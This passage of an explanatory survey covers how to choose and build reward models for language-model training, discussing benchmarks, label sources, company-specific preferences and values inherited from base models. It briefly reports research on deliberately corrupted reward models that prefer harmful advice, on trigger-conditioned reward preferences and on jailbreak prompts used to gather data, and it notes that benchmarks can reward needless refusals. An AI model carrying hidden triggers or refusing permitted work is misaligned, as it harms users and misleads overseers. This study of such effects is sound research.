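All of these experiments used policies of about 3 billion parameters or fewer, answers of at most 512 tokens and at most four passes over the prompts. Larger policies may behave differently. In the test with four public reward models, the best reward model differed among the three policies with 1 billion parameters but was the same for all three with 3 billion. Three policies of each size are too few to establish a trend.

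The choice of simulated ground truth matters more. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* repeats the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct runs with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the ground truth instead of ArmoRM. Five smaller or similar-sized reward models from the same Skywork series ranked fifth to ninth out of 13 with ArmoRM as the ground truth, but first to fifth with the Skywork model.

The policy, the prompts and the training method had not changed. A reward model will tend to look like a good teacher if it shares training data or its makers' choices with the judge, whatever its variance or public benchmark accuracy. Before using any of these measures, a developer has to decide whose judgement counts as the ground truth.

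## Whose preferences a general benchmark records

A public benchmark, like a simulated experiment, needs a judge to decide which answer to each prompt counts as right. Builders have based those decisions on checkable facts, language model judgments, crowd votes, and rules they wrote or adopted.

### Where the right answers come from

RewardBench 2 mixes several of these sources. Malik and colleagues checked every Math item by hand because even strong models graded unreliably. For Factuality, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Those items probably include the contested questions, and any error that both models share would remain in the benchmark.

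Even a constraint that a program can check may involve a judgement. If a user asks for an answer without the letter u, one answer may be excellent but contain a u, while another obeys the constraint but is poor. Malik and colleagues thought it unclear which is better, so they took all four answers to each prompt from the same model, which kept quality roughly equal, and dropped the constraints that damaged answers most. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a company's assistant will face such trade-offs, and someone has to decide which answer it should prefer.

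Other benchmarks use people's or models' preferences directly. Frick and colleagues' human-vote set records what visitors to Chatbot Arena liked, and the RMB benchmark uses a language model's judgments of answers to real users' prompts. Malik and colleagues avoided both approaches because they did not want to prescribe subjective preferences as training targets.

The source of the labels seems to affect the ranking. Among the 14 PPO reward models that Malik and colleagues did not deliberately make bad, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at about 0.81 with accuracy on Frick and colleagues' correctness set, but only at about 0.46 with accuracy on the crowd votes (calculated here from the published scores). Some of that gap probably arises because the models' accuracies on the votes all lie within four points of one another. With so few models, the true value behind the 0.46 could plausibly be anywhere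 from about −0.1 to 0.8.

### What the Safety score leaves out

The Safety domain rests on rules. Malik and colleagues adapted them from CoCoNot, a 2024 collection of requests that a language model should not simply fulfil. They wanted to be conservative where users may disagree about what a model should do, so they left out four of its categories:

- subjective matters, such as which side is right in a political dispute;
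- underspecified queries, where a model could either guess or ask what the user means;
- humanizing requests, such as asking a chatbot about its childhood;
- modality limitations, such as asking a text-only model for a picture.

Companies differ on how an assistant should answer many questions. A companion app may want its assistant to play along when asked about its childhood, while a bank may forbid it. One company may want a direct opinion on a political question, and another a neutral summary. A reward model's Safety score doesn't show how the model would judge such answers.

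Language models already respond in largely the same way to prompts in the remaining categories. Most recent models refused when the rules required it, so Malik and colleagues had to use weaker or deliberately permissive models, and prompts designed to get around a model's rules, to collect enough wrong answers. This helps explain why all 21 models in their table of top results score between 88 and 97 on Safety, but between 35 and 66 on precise instruction following.

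The items also favor refusals. Malik and colleagues describe each item as having one answer that at least partly declines and three that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score well on such a set, so a company worried about needless refusals needs another test.

An overall benchmark score can hide a reversal of values. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful preferences. Two Llama-based models then preferred harmful advice in 86 to 97% of held-out pairs from other domains, yet they lost less than 5.5 points on the overall benchmark score and still outscored an unaltered Qwen-based reward model. Fine-tuning on a harmless control data set did not have this effect. Because the models were deliberately corrupted, the experiment doesn't show how often such reversals occur in ordinary downloaded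 models. But a score that barely changes when a reward model starts to prefer harmful advice can't be expected to reveal a difference over house style or political neutrality.

### Two firms and one request

One RewardBench 2 example shows how written rules can conflict. A user asks for a detailed guide to making a homemade tattoo gun. The benchmark marks a refusal that cites infection and scarring as correct, and three sets of instructions as wrong.

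Suppose firm A runs a study assistant for teenagers, and its rules forbid instructions for devices that pierce the skin. It would keep the benchmark's label, which prefers the refusal. Firm B sells parts to professional tattooists, and its rules require the assistant to explain how equipment works and how to sterilise it, so it would prefer a careful guide and treat the refusal as an error. Each label is correct under that firm's rules, but a reward model has to score one of the two answers higher, so it will be wrong for one of the firms.

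Let $q$ be the share of test prompts on which the firms' rules conflict in this way, $s$ the reward model's accuracy on the rest, and $a$ the share of disputed prompts on which it sides with firm A. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_A = (1-q)s + qa, \qquad \text{accuracy}_B = (1-q)s + q(1-a).$$

A reward model's average accuracy across firms A and B cannot exceed $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the share of prompts on which the firms disagree. Suppose they disagree on a fifth of the prompts and the model is 95% accurate on the rest. If it matches A's preference on every disputed prompt, it is 96% accurate for A and 76% for B. If it matches each firm's preference on half of them, it is 86% accurate for both. A benchmark that omits the disputed prompts would give it a score of 95% in either case.

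Pooling the two firms' labels would not help. If a share $p$ of the labels on the tattoo prompt favours refusal, the standard training loss is smallest when the refusal scores $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher than the guide. With equal numbers of labels from each firm, the difference is zero, and a policy would learn nothing from the comparison. With 70% of the labels from firm A, the difference is 0.85, so the refusal still scores higher, as firm A would want, but by a smaller margin than if all the labels were firm A's. The same arithmetic applies to crowd votes, where the majority's preferred response scores higher, but by less when the minority is larger.

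A reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt. If each firm adds its rule to the prompt, the prompts differ, and one reward model could score answers correctly for both firms. This works only if the model's scores depend on the rule.

### When the prompt states the preference

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested something close to this with 1,097 items and 24 set-ups of reward models and judges. For each item, language models wrote four answers to the same request that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Another model then rewrote the request in four ways, so that each version best suited a different answer. In one item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a longer, chatty one.

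Each answer is therefore right for only one of the four prompts. A reward model with fixed preferences, however good, would pick the same answer every time and be right on exactly 25% of the prompts. Judging general quality well can't raise that score, so RMGAP isolates whether a reward model adapts to the request.

The best result was 49.3%, from Qwen3-235B, a large general model that ranked all four answers at once. Four reward models also appear in RewardBench 2's table of top results, which allows a direct comparison.

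| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP, best of four | RMGAP, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 46.6 | 68.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 49.2 | 70.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 45.3 | 67.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 64.7 |

All four do far worse on RMGAP, though both benchmarks mostly involve picking the one right answer out of four. The top two swap places, but the order is otherwise the same. General skill and adaptability are therefore somewhat related, at least in this small group, but a model can score high on the first and still often fail on the second.

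The wording of a prompt also affects how models rank answers. Zhou and Li wrote two paraphrases of every prompt and counted how often a model ranked the four answers in the same order under all three wordings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%, though they were nearly equally accurate. The measure is strict, because four answers have 24 possible orders. Still, a company that puts its rules into the prompt should expect the phrasing of a rule to change some verdicts.

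RMGAP's preferences also differ considerably from a company policy. They concern style, while all four answers are meant to be acceptable in substance, and Zhou and Li filtered out standard refusals. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked a fifth of the items. Zhou and Li did not train any policy models, and they say it remains to be tested whether a better score leads to a better one.

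### When the reward model has to guess

*Personalized RewardBench* uses real users' questions about art, lifestyle and society, each with criteria for what that user wanted from an answer. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that met the criteria and a rejected answer that avoided them. Human annotators rated the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 on the user's criteria and the rejected answers about 1.5. Ratings for factual accuracy were close, at 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers and 4.6 to 4.7 for the rejected ones. The pairs therefore differ mainly in personal fit, though the rejected answers also scored somewhat lower on every measure of general quality.

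No reward model exceeded 75.9% accuracy in any of the three subject areas, where guessing gives 50%. RewardBench 2's leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 68.5%, slightly behind the older InternLM2-7B-Reward at 70.9%. Both results are better than they look because the main test gave the reward models no information about the user. They could beat chance only because personal wishes partly overlap with what most people like, and perhaps because of the small difference in general quality.

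The reward models became less accurate when they were given the user's past questions. When a separate model first turned that history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. The paper also mentions a nearly perfect "oracle" result, presumably obtained by giving the models the true criteria. A reward model may therefore be able to apply a preference it could not infer, which is encouraging for an organisation that has already written down its preferences.

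To test whether these accuracies predict results, the researchers used six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger model graded the policy's answers against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between the benchmark and these grades was only 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16. The correlations were lower for two earlier sets of personal preferences, at 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO and 0.09 each for best-of-16.

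Six reward models are too few to support the paper's claim of a strong correlation. The 95% range for the PPO figure is roughly −0.6 to 0.9, and with six models, swapping two neighbours in one of the rankings can change the rank correlation by as much as 0.29. The paper notes that it measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs per subject area. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

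### From ranking answers to writing them

Training a separate policy for every user would cost far too much, so personal reward models usually steer a shared policy while it writes. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied how well accuracy predicts results in that setting. At each step, the system takes the policy's most likely next tokens and chooses the token $v$ with the highest value of

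$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $r_u$ is the reward model for user $u$, and $\lambda$ sets its influence. They define policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which this combined score, added up over the whole answer, is higher for the answer that the user preferred.

Their simplest data set contains summaries of Reddit posts, and its users differ in one style preference. The table gives results for the largest policy, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

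| Method | Trained for each user? | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRE | Yes | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| MPU-Avg | Yes | 77.8 | 52.9 |
| MPU | Yes | 76.8 | 55.1 |
| Global | No | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| VPL | Yes | 68.7 | 60.7 |
| PReF | Yes | 65.3 | 49.7 |
| GenARM | No | 53.7 | 62.6 |
| Global-V2 | No | 38.7 | 62.5 |
| *Policy alone, no reward model* | | | *64.6* |

Only LoRE, which blends a few shared reward functions in different proportions for each user, did better than using no reward model. Rezk and colleagues report a Kendall correlation between the two accuracies of 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger ones. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.08 means the rankings agree on about 54% of pairs. Without LoRE, the order in the table is mostly reversed.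 This may be because the least accurate reward models had little influence on the combined score, so it depended mostly on the policy, which was fairly accurate on its own.

Policy accuracy is measured on text that already exists, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a test in which the policy writes a title for a researcher's abstract and the test compares it with the title the researcher chose. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, a general reward model with 85.0% accuracy and a personal one with 65.6% gave the same word overlap with the real titles, 46.0. Without a reward model, the policy scored 45.5 on its own and 48.9 when shown a few similar examples of the researcher's own titles.

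The general reward model preferred the titles it had steered over the unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, so an evaluation that relied on it would have made the steering look highly successful.

These results apply less directly to a company that trains its own policy. The reward models had at most half a billion parameters, and most had learned to score complete answers rather than single words added to an unfinished one. Some scores were also the same to one decimal place (46.0), which suggests that the reward models hardly changed what the policy wrote. PPO optimizes much harder against the reward model, so differences in accuracy that had no effect in these results might help or hurt a policy trained with PPO.

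### Preferences that do not survive training

A company might train a reward model on its own preferences instead of using a general one. But an early study found that a reward model can disagree with many of the labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small, 435-million-parameter reward model before and after training on Anthropic's data set of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

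| Effect of training | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the human choice before and after | 48% |
| Began to agree | 26% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% |
| Agreed before, disagreed after | 8% |

Training therefore worked overall, but the reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of all pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. They also had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer as helpful or harmless. Its labels agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. The two models were trained separately and tended to disagree with the same human labels, which suggests many of those labels were doubtful.

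Label noise might explain nearly all of Revel and colleagues' 26%. Suppose annotators judge independently and each gives the majority's answer with probability $p$. Two of them then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The 63% agreement that Wang and colleagues cite, probably for this data set, gives $p \approx 0.755$. A reward model that had learned the majority's view perfectly would match a new annotator only about 75% of the time, and this one matched 74% of the time. The 26% is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of human values that the reward model failed to learn.

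Noise doesn't explain all of the findings. The reward model disagreed with the human choices more often when answers were rewritten in a more positive tone. Training had raised the reward for harmless answers from 0.85 points below harmful ones to 2.09 points above, all else being equal. It had also reduced the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 points, but 0.81 remained. A reward model trained on a company's own labels may likewise reward qualities that nobody asked for. Disagreement among the company's annotators also limits how accurate the model can be.

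### Reweighting an existing benchmark

Building a new benchmark takes work, so it would be convenient to adapt an old one. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, call this benchmark alignment. An ordinary benchmark counts every question equally. Their method gives question $m$ a weight $w_m$ and scores model $i$ as

$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{i,m},$$

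where $x_{i,m}$ is the model's result on that question. It then adjusts the weights with the same loss that trains a reward model, applied to pairs of whole models instead of pairs of answers. An outside ranking determines which model in each pair should score higher. Questions that help to reproduce the outside ranking gain weight, and the resulting score can rank models that were not in it.

Gutierrez and colleagues tested it on results from more than 4,000 language models on about 21,000 questions. They learned the weights from smaller models and checked them on larger ones. The outside rankings came from existing reward models, which scored each language model's answers to a separate test. The table shows the rank correlation with the outside ranking for models with at least 70 billion parameters.

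| Outside ranking | All questions equal | Best single task | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, by ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, by a GPT-2 reward model | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, by ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, by a reward model called DPA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The weights generalise to larger models, and in three of the four cases the improvement is large. In the second row, where the original benchmark had almost no relation to the outside ranking, reweighting was barely better than using only the most relevant of the 52 tasks. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method suits benchmarks that already measure roughly the right thing.

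The experiment ranked language models, and the method would be harder to use on reward models. The best results required around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. In hindsight, 20 well-chosen models would often have been enough, but the team found no way to identify them in advance. RewardBench 2 has far fewer than 5,000 prompts. An outside ranking of reward models by their results would also require training a policy with each one, and a developer who had done that would already know which of those models was best.

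Firm B could give the tattoo prompt a negative weight, so that a reward model would lose points for preferring the refusal. But reweighting can't measure how a reward model handles political opinions if the benchmark has no prompts about them.

### Where a general score still informs

Much of what makes an answer good is the same for almost everyone. Firms A and B both want correct arithmetic, true statements and answers to the question the user asked. In the formula for the two firms, this shared part is $(1-q)s$, and it dominates when $q$ is small. General accuracy on these shared preferences helps predict results, as Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 results showed on tests that mostly had checkable answers.

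Rezk and colleagues' results support this view. On PRISM, a data set of preferences from a varied group of people, a single reward model trained on everyone's choices predicted individual users' choices better than all seven personal methods did, scoring 77.9% against 52.8% to 74.3%. On a larger test sample, it led the best personal method by less than two points, 64.5% to 62.7%. The single model probably did better partly because people share a standard of quality, and partly because each new user had supplied only about 15 choices, too few to learn much from. An organisation can collect thousands of labels under one set of rules, so it has a better chance of beating a general reward model than a method that has only a few choices from each user.

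A general score is much weaker evidence of which reward model suits a company's rules on refusals, opinions or tone, and $q$ may not be small for a company whose products depend on those rules.

These studies test reward models against the preferences of individual users, groups of annotators or invented styles, not against a single organisation's written policy, so it is uncertain how far their results carry over to one. A written policy should be easier to apply than a personal taste, because it is explicit and the developer can put it in the prompt. But a policy also contains exceptions, instructions to refuse and rules that conflict with each other. RMGAP, the only one of these tests that states its preferences in the prompt, left out standard refusals.

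## Values a reward model takes from its base model

A company can choose whose preferences go into its labels, but its reward model will also have leanings that come from its base model, the language model it started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared leading reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The two groups ranked words for certain values differently, and the difference was already present in the base models.

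### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, called exhaustive token search. The researchers had a reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Gemma models about 256,000, few enough to score them all, so the search always finds the highest-scoring one-token answer. The team learned less from the words a trained policy was most likely to say, because common words such as "The" and "A" ranked highest.

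The search covered ten reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. One developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across all pairs of the ten models, the base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently the two ranked the tokens.

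Some leanings seem to have causes other than the base model. The reward models also gave low scores to plain references to groups of people, such as "Jews" and "Black people", and the team thinks this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness.

### Agency and communion

For the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording. They scored words from two lists that psychologists compiled. One list covers agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "family" and "friendship"). The other covers five moral themes. The table shows which group of reward models ranked each kind of word higher.

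| Kind of word | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

The first three rows are the most convincing because the order reversed when the question was reversed. If Gemma-based reward models just gave higher scores to familiar words like "love", they would rank those words higher in answer to either question. The order did not reverse for authority, loyalty and sanctity, so those differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

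The differences for agency and communion had effect sizes (Cohen's $d$) of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. When two normal distributions are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is larger than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect, though by the usual convention it falls between small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

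The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models is also relative, since both had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

One of the six Llama-based reward models is ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as the ground truth in most of their experiments. A reward model used as the ground truth can therefore have biases inherited from its base model.

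### Tracing the split to the base models

If the leanings come from the base models, those models should show them before any reward training. Christian and colleagues measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher, and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The order again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Both the finished assistants and the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text, showed this pattern.

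A second test treats the difference between two language models as if a reward had caused it. It reverses the rule that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If model 1 is the start and model 2 the result, solving for the reward gives

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt and so doesn't affect their order. This is the implicit reward that would turn the first model into the second. Nobody has to have trained either model that way for the formula to apply.

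In practice, the log-ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever say. A junk token whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-8}$ has a log-ratio of 9.2, while a real answer that goes from 10% to 60% has only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

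where $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. The real answer now scores 0.63 and the junk token practically zero. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". With the prompt format used in training, the measure put all ten words at the top of its ranking.

They then calculated the implicit reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. Of the roughly 85,500 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" the second lowest, just above a piece of formatting code. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 assistant with a Llama 3 assistant, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

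The gap generally grew with model size. That doesn't necessarily mean larger models hold the value more strongly, because the measure also rises when a model puts more probability on one answer. The comparison of 21 pairs also covers only two words and one question.

### How much preference training removes

The public reward models differed in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. In the main runs, which used about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the agency and communion gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stayed about the same.

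Each reward model's word rankings had moved closer to the other's. The Gemma-based model ranked agency words such as "choice" higher than before, and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model ranked "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

The team also trained more pairs of reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 examples from a different collection. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. It took roughly 100,000 examples or more to mitigate the gap.

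That figure doesn't hold for every reward model. One built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leaned towards communion more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during the Skywork run and was still there with 106,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between the public Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models in the GRM series, which were trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The GRM method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings, but nobody has tested that separately.

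Razin and colleagues' experiment with six policies included one GRM model built on Llama and one built on Gemma. A developer could not tell from their similar RewardBench scores that the two might lean towards different values.

The controlled runs used reward models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might remove more of the base model's influence.

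The content of the pairs probably matters as much as their number. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference data often express nearly the same values. Such pairs contain little information about whether an answer should stress freedom or friendship, so they do little to correct the base model's leaning. Bhatia and colleagues also made synthetic pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, and training on those did change the values a policy expressed. A company with a few thousand labels may therefore do better than the 100,000 figure suggests if the two answers in each pair differ on the values it cares about, though nobody has tested this on reward models.

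### Longer answers

Single words are very different from the answers an assistant writes. Christian and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but those answers were still short strings built to score well.

RewardBench 2 gives some evidence from ordinary answers. Malik and colleagues' reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached nearly the same overall score, 73.3 and 72.8, but the Qwen-based one scored about 10 points lower on Safety. Later training of the base model also seems to affect Safety scores. Reward models built on the DPO and final versions of Tulu 3 8B scored more than three points lower on Safety than one built on the SFT version, and the team saw the same pattern in the Tulu models themselves. These gaps could partly come from differences in how the team trained each reward model.

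A reward model may also inherit a preference for certain writing styles. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models scored text higher or lower when it was typical of a particular language model. They measured how much more predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model than to a panel of others. The correlations between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Familiarity may explain part of these correlations. In *Who Judges Matters*, a 2026 study of language models as judges, adjusting for how predictable a text was to the judge removed 61% of the measured preference for the judge's own model family.

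One test by Fein and colleagues suggests that the training recipe can matter more than the base model. They measured how often a reward model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions the model otherwise got right.

| Reward model | Base family | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen | 24% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama | 31% |
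| Ai2's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Llama | 58% |

The two Skywork models share a training recipe and differ by 7 points. The two Llama-based models come from different developers and differ by 27. Each reward model was tested on a slightly different set of questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Whether the leanings reach the policy

Christian and colleagues write that the bias shows up in language models trained with these reward models, but they inferred this from the words that score highest. They did not train a policy with any of the reward models.

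In theory, even a small leaning in the reward model can matter. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a score difference of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. Suppose a policy starts out giving a warm answer 67% of the time and a frank one 33%, and both are equally good. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward model that scores the warm answer just 0.05 higher would raise its share to 85%, while one that scores the frank answer 0.05 higher would cut the warm answer's share to 43%. Real training runs usually stop well short of this optimum.

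In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a preference deliberately trained into reward models lost most of its strength in the resulting policies. The reward models were trained to favour a particular kind of response when a document contained a trigger. This preference raised the reward by 0.48 on one data set and 0.53 on another, but the matching effect in the trained policies was only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17 to 23% of the original signal. The percentage is a rough guide because it depends on the scale of the reward, and a preference inherited from the base model that affects every answer might carry over differently from one tied to a trigger.

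Research on how policies acquire values also suggests that training against a reward model has a modest effect. Bhatia and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on contested topics throughout training and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in the models' stances. In one run, it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. PPO on a standard preference set then raised the share of supporting answers by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from PPO as small, but a 20-point shift on climate change would matter to a company that wants its assistant to stay neutral.

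*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports larger changes from preference training in Olmo-3-7B, an open model from Ai2. The model's values changed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning, which used only rewards that a program could verify. It became less cautious after DPO. These results don't show how a learned reward model would have affected its values.

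Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They gave language models scenes in which someone must comment on something like a friend's bad cake. They used the replies to estimate how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind. They trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, using DPO and PPO.

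The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The Qwen policies put more weight on being informative from the start, and the two families never fully converged. This resembles what happened to the reward models, but here the policy's base model varied, while all the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM.

One result hints that a reward model can make different policies more alike. Murthy and colleagues also estimated the balance a speaker wants to project between kindness (0) and informativeness (1). After PPO, all four combinations of policy and data ended near 0.7. After DPO, the Qwen policies were close to 1 and the Llama policies stayed lower. ArmoRM might explain the similar PPO results, but so might some other difference between PPO and DPO.

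### Sharing a base with the policy

Matching a reward model to the policy's lineage helped in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, but these findings suggest it can also have a drawback. If both start from the same base model, the policy begins with that model's leanings, the KL penalty keeps it close to them, and the reward model may score them highly too. Annotators would then have to supply enough contrary examples to overcome all three effects. Fein and colleagues similarly warn that a policy could earn extra reward for matching its base model's style, whatever the quality of its answers.

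The Tulu-based and Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment were built from the same pretrained model, so they probably shared most of what they inherited from pretraining. Swapping one for the other would therefore be a poor way to escape Llama's leanings. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that a developer has to accept those leanings in exchange for better training.

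Switching to a reward model from another family would be a bigger change, but Dou and colleagues' results suggest that it need not ruin training. The new model would also bring its own family's leanings. A company that moved from Gemma to Qwen to weaken a leaning toward communion would probably end up with a stronger one. Scoring value-laden words with each candidate would reveal such a difference before training.

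To measure how much a reward model's base model affects a policy's values, researchers would need to train copies of the same policy with reward models that differ only in their base family, then compare the values in the copies' answers. If they used a Llama policy and reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, they could also measure how much the policy's general performance gains from sharing a family with its reward model.

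## Building a reward model for one's own rules and policy

A downloaded reward model comes with another developer's base model, prompts and labelling rules. Malik and colleagues recommend taking the recipe of a high-ranked reward model, meaning its way of collecting pairs and training on them, and applying it within one's own training set-up. For a company with its own rules, that comes to six steps:

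1. Build the reward model from the company's own fine-tuned model.
2. Take prompts from the coming training run, and set some aside for testing.
3. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt.
4. Label the answers by the company's rules and turn the labels into preference pairs.
5. Train the reward model on the pairs.
6. When the policy has changed noticeably, sample and label new answers and train the reward model again.

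Malik and colleagues' experiment supports the choice of base model and, less firmly, the choice of prompts, and it also informs the fifth step. Developers usually make a single pass over the preference pairs to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best combinations of base model and data in the experiment used two. Several reward models that worked well in PPO were also trained for more than one pass. For every base model, training on the Tulu and Skywork pairs together gave a higher average benchmark score than training on either set alone, so a company need not discard public data when it adds its own.

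The third step can fail if the policy never writes the answer that the rules call for. Suppose a bank forbids its assistant to predict share prices, but the policy predicts them every time. All twelve samples will then break the rule, and no pair will include a compliant answer for the reward model to learn from. *Apertus* (2025) describes a way around this problem, used for the Swiss AI Initiative's open language model of the same name. The developers collected ten answers per prompt from their own model and added answers from other models, some of which were told to write as a persona based on the project's written charter. Mixing sources also guards against the weakness that Razin and colleagues found in their Pythia experiment, where reward models trained only on the policy's answers were the least accurate on answers from other sources.

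### Fresh answers against stored ones

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers the second version of the Swiss model, directly compares the two sources of answers by applying DPO in two ways to the same 8-billion-parameter model with the same collection of prompts. Offline DPO used stored answers from 24 other models. In online DPO, the current policy wrote new answers to each batch of prompts, and a judge model scored them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became the preference pair.

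| Test of instruction following | Before | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.2 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| Multi-IF | 74.0 | 77.2 | 81.4 |

Fresh answers clearly worked better here, although the two runs also used different judges. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the offline pairs on four qualities, while a 27-billion-parameter one scored the online pairs only on helpfulness. The pairs trained the policy directly, so the result supports labelling the policy's own answers but doesn't show how much those labels would improve a separate reward model.

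With online DPO alone, the 70-billion-parameter version began to write short, brittle answers. The team fixed this by running offline DPO first. A company whose policy is still weak may also need to train it on some stored answers from better models before relying on the policy's own.

### Annotators with a guide, or a model with principles

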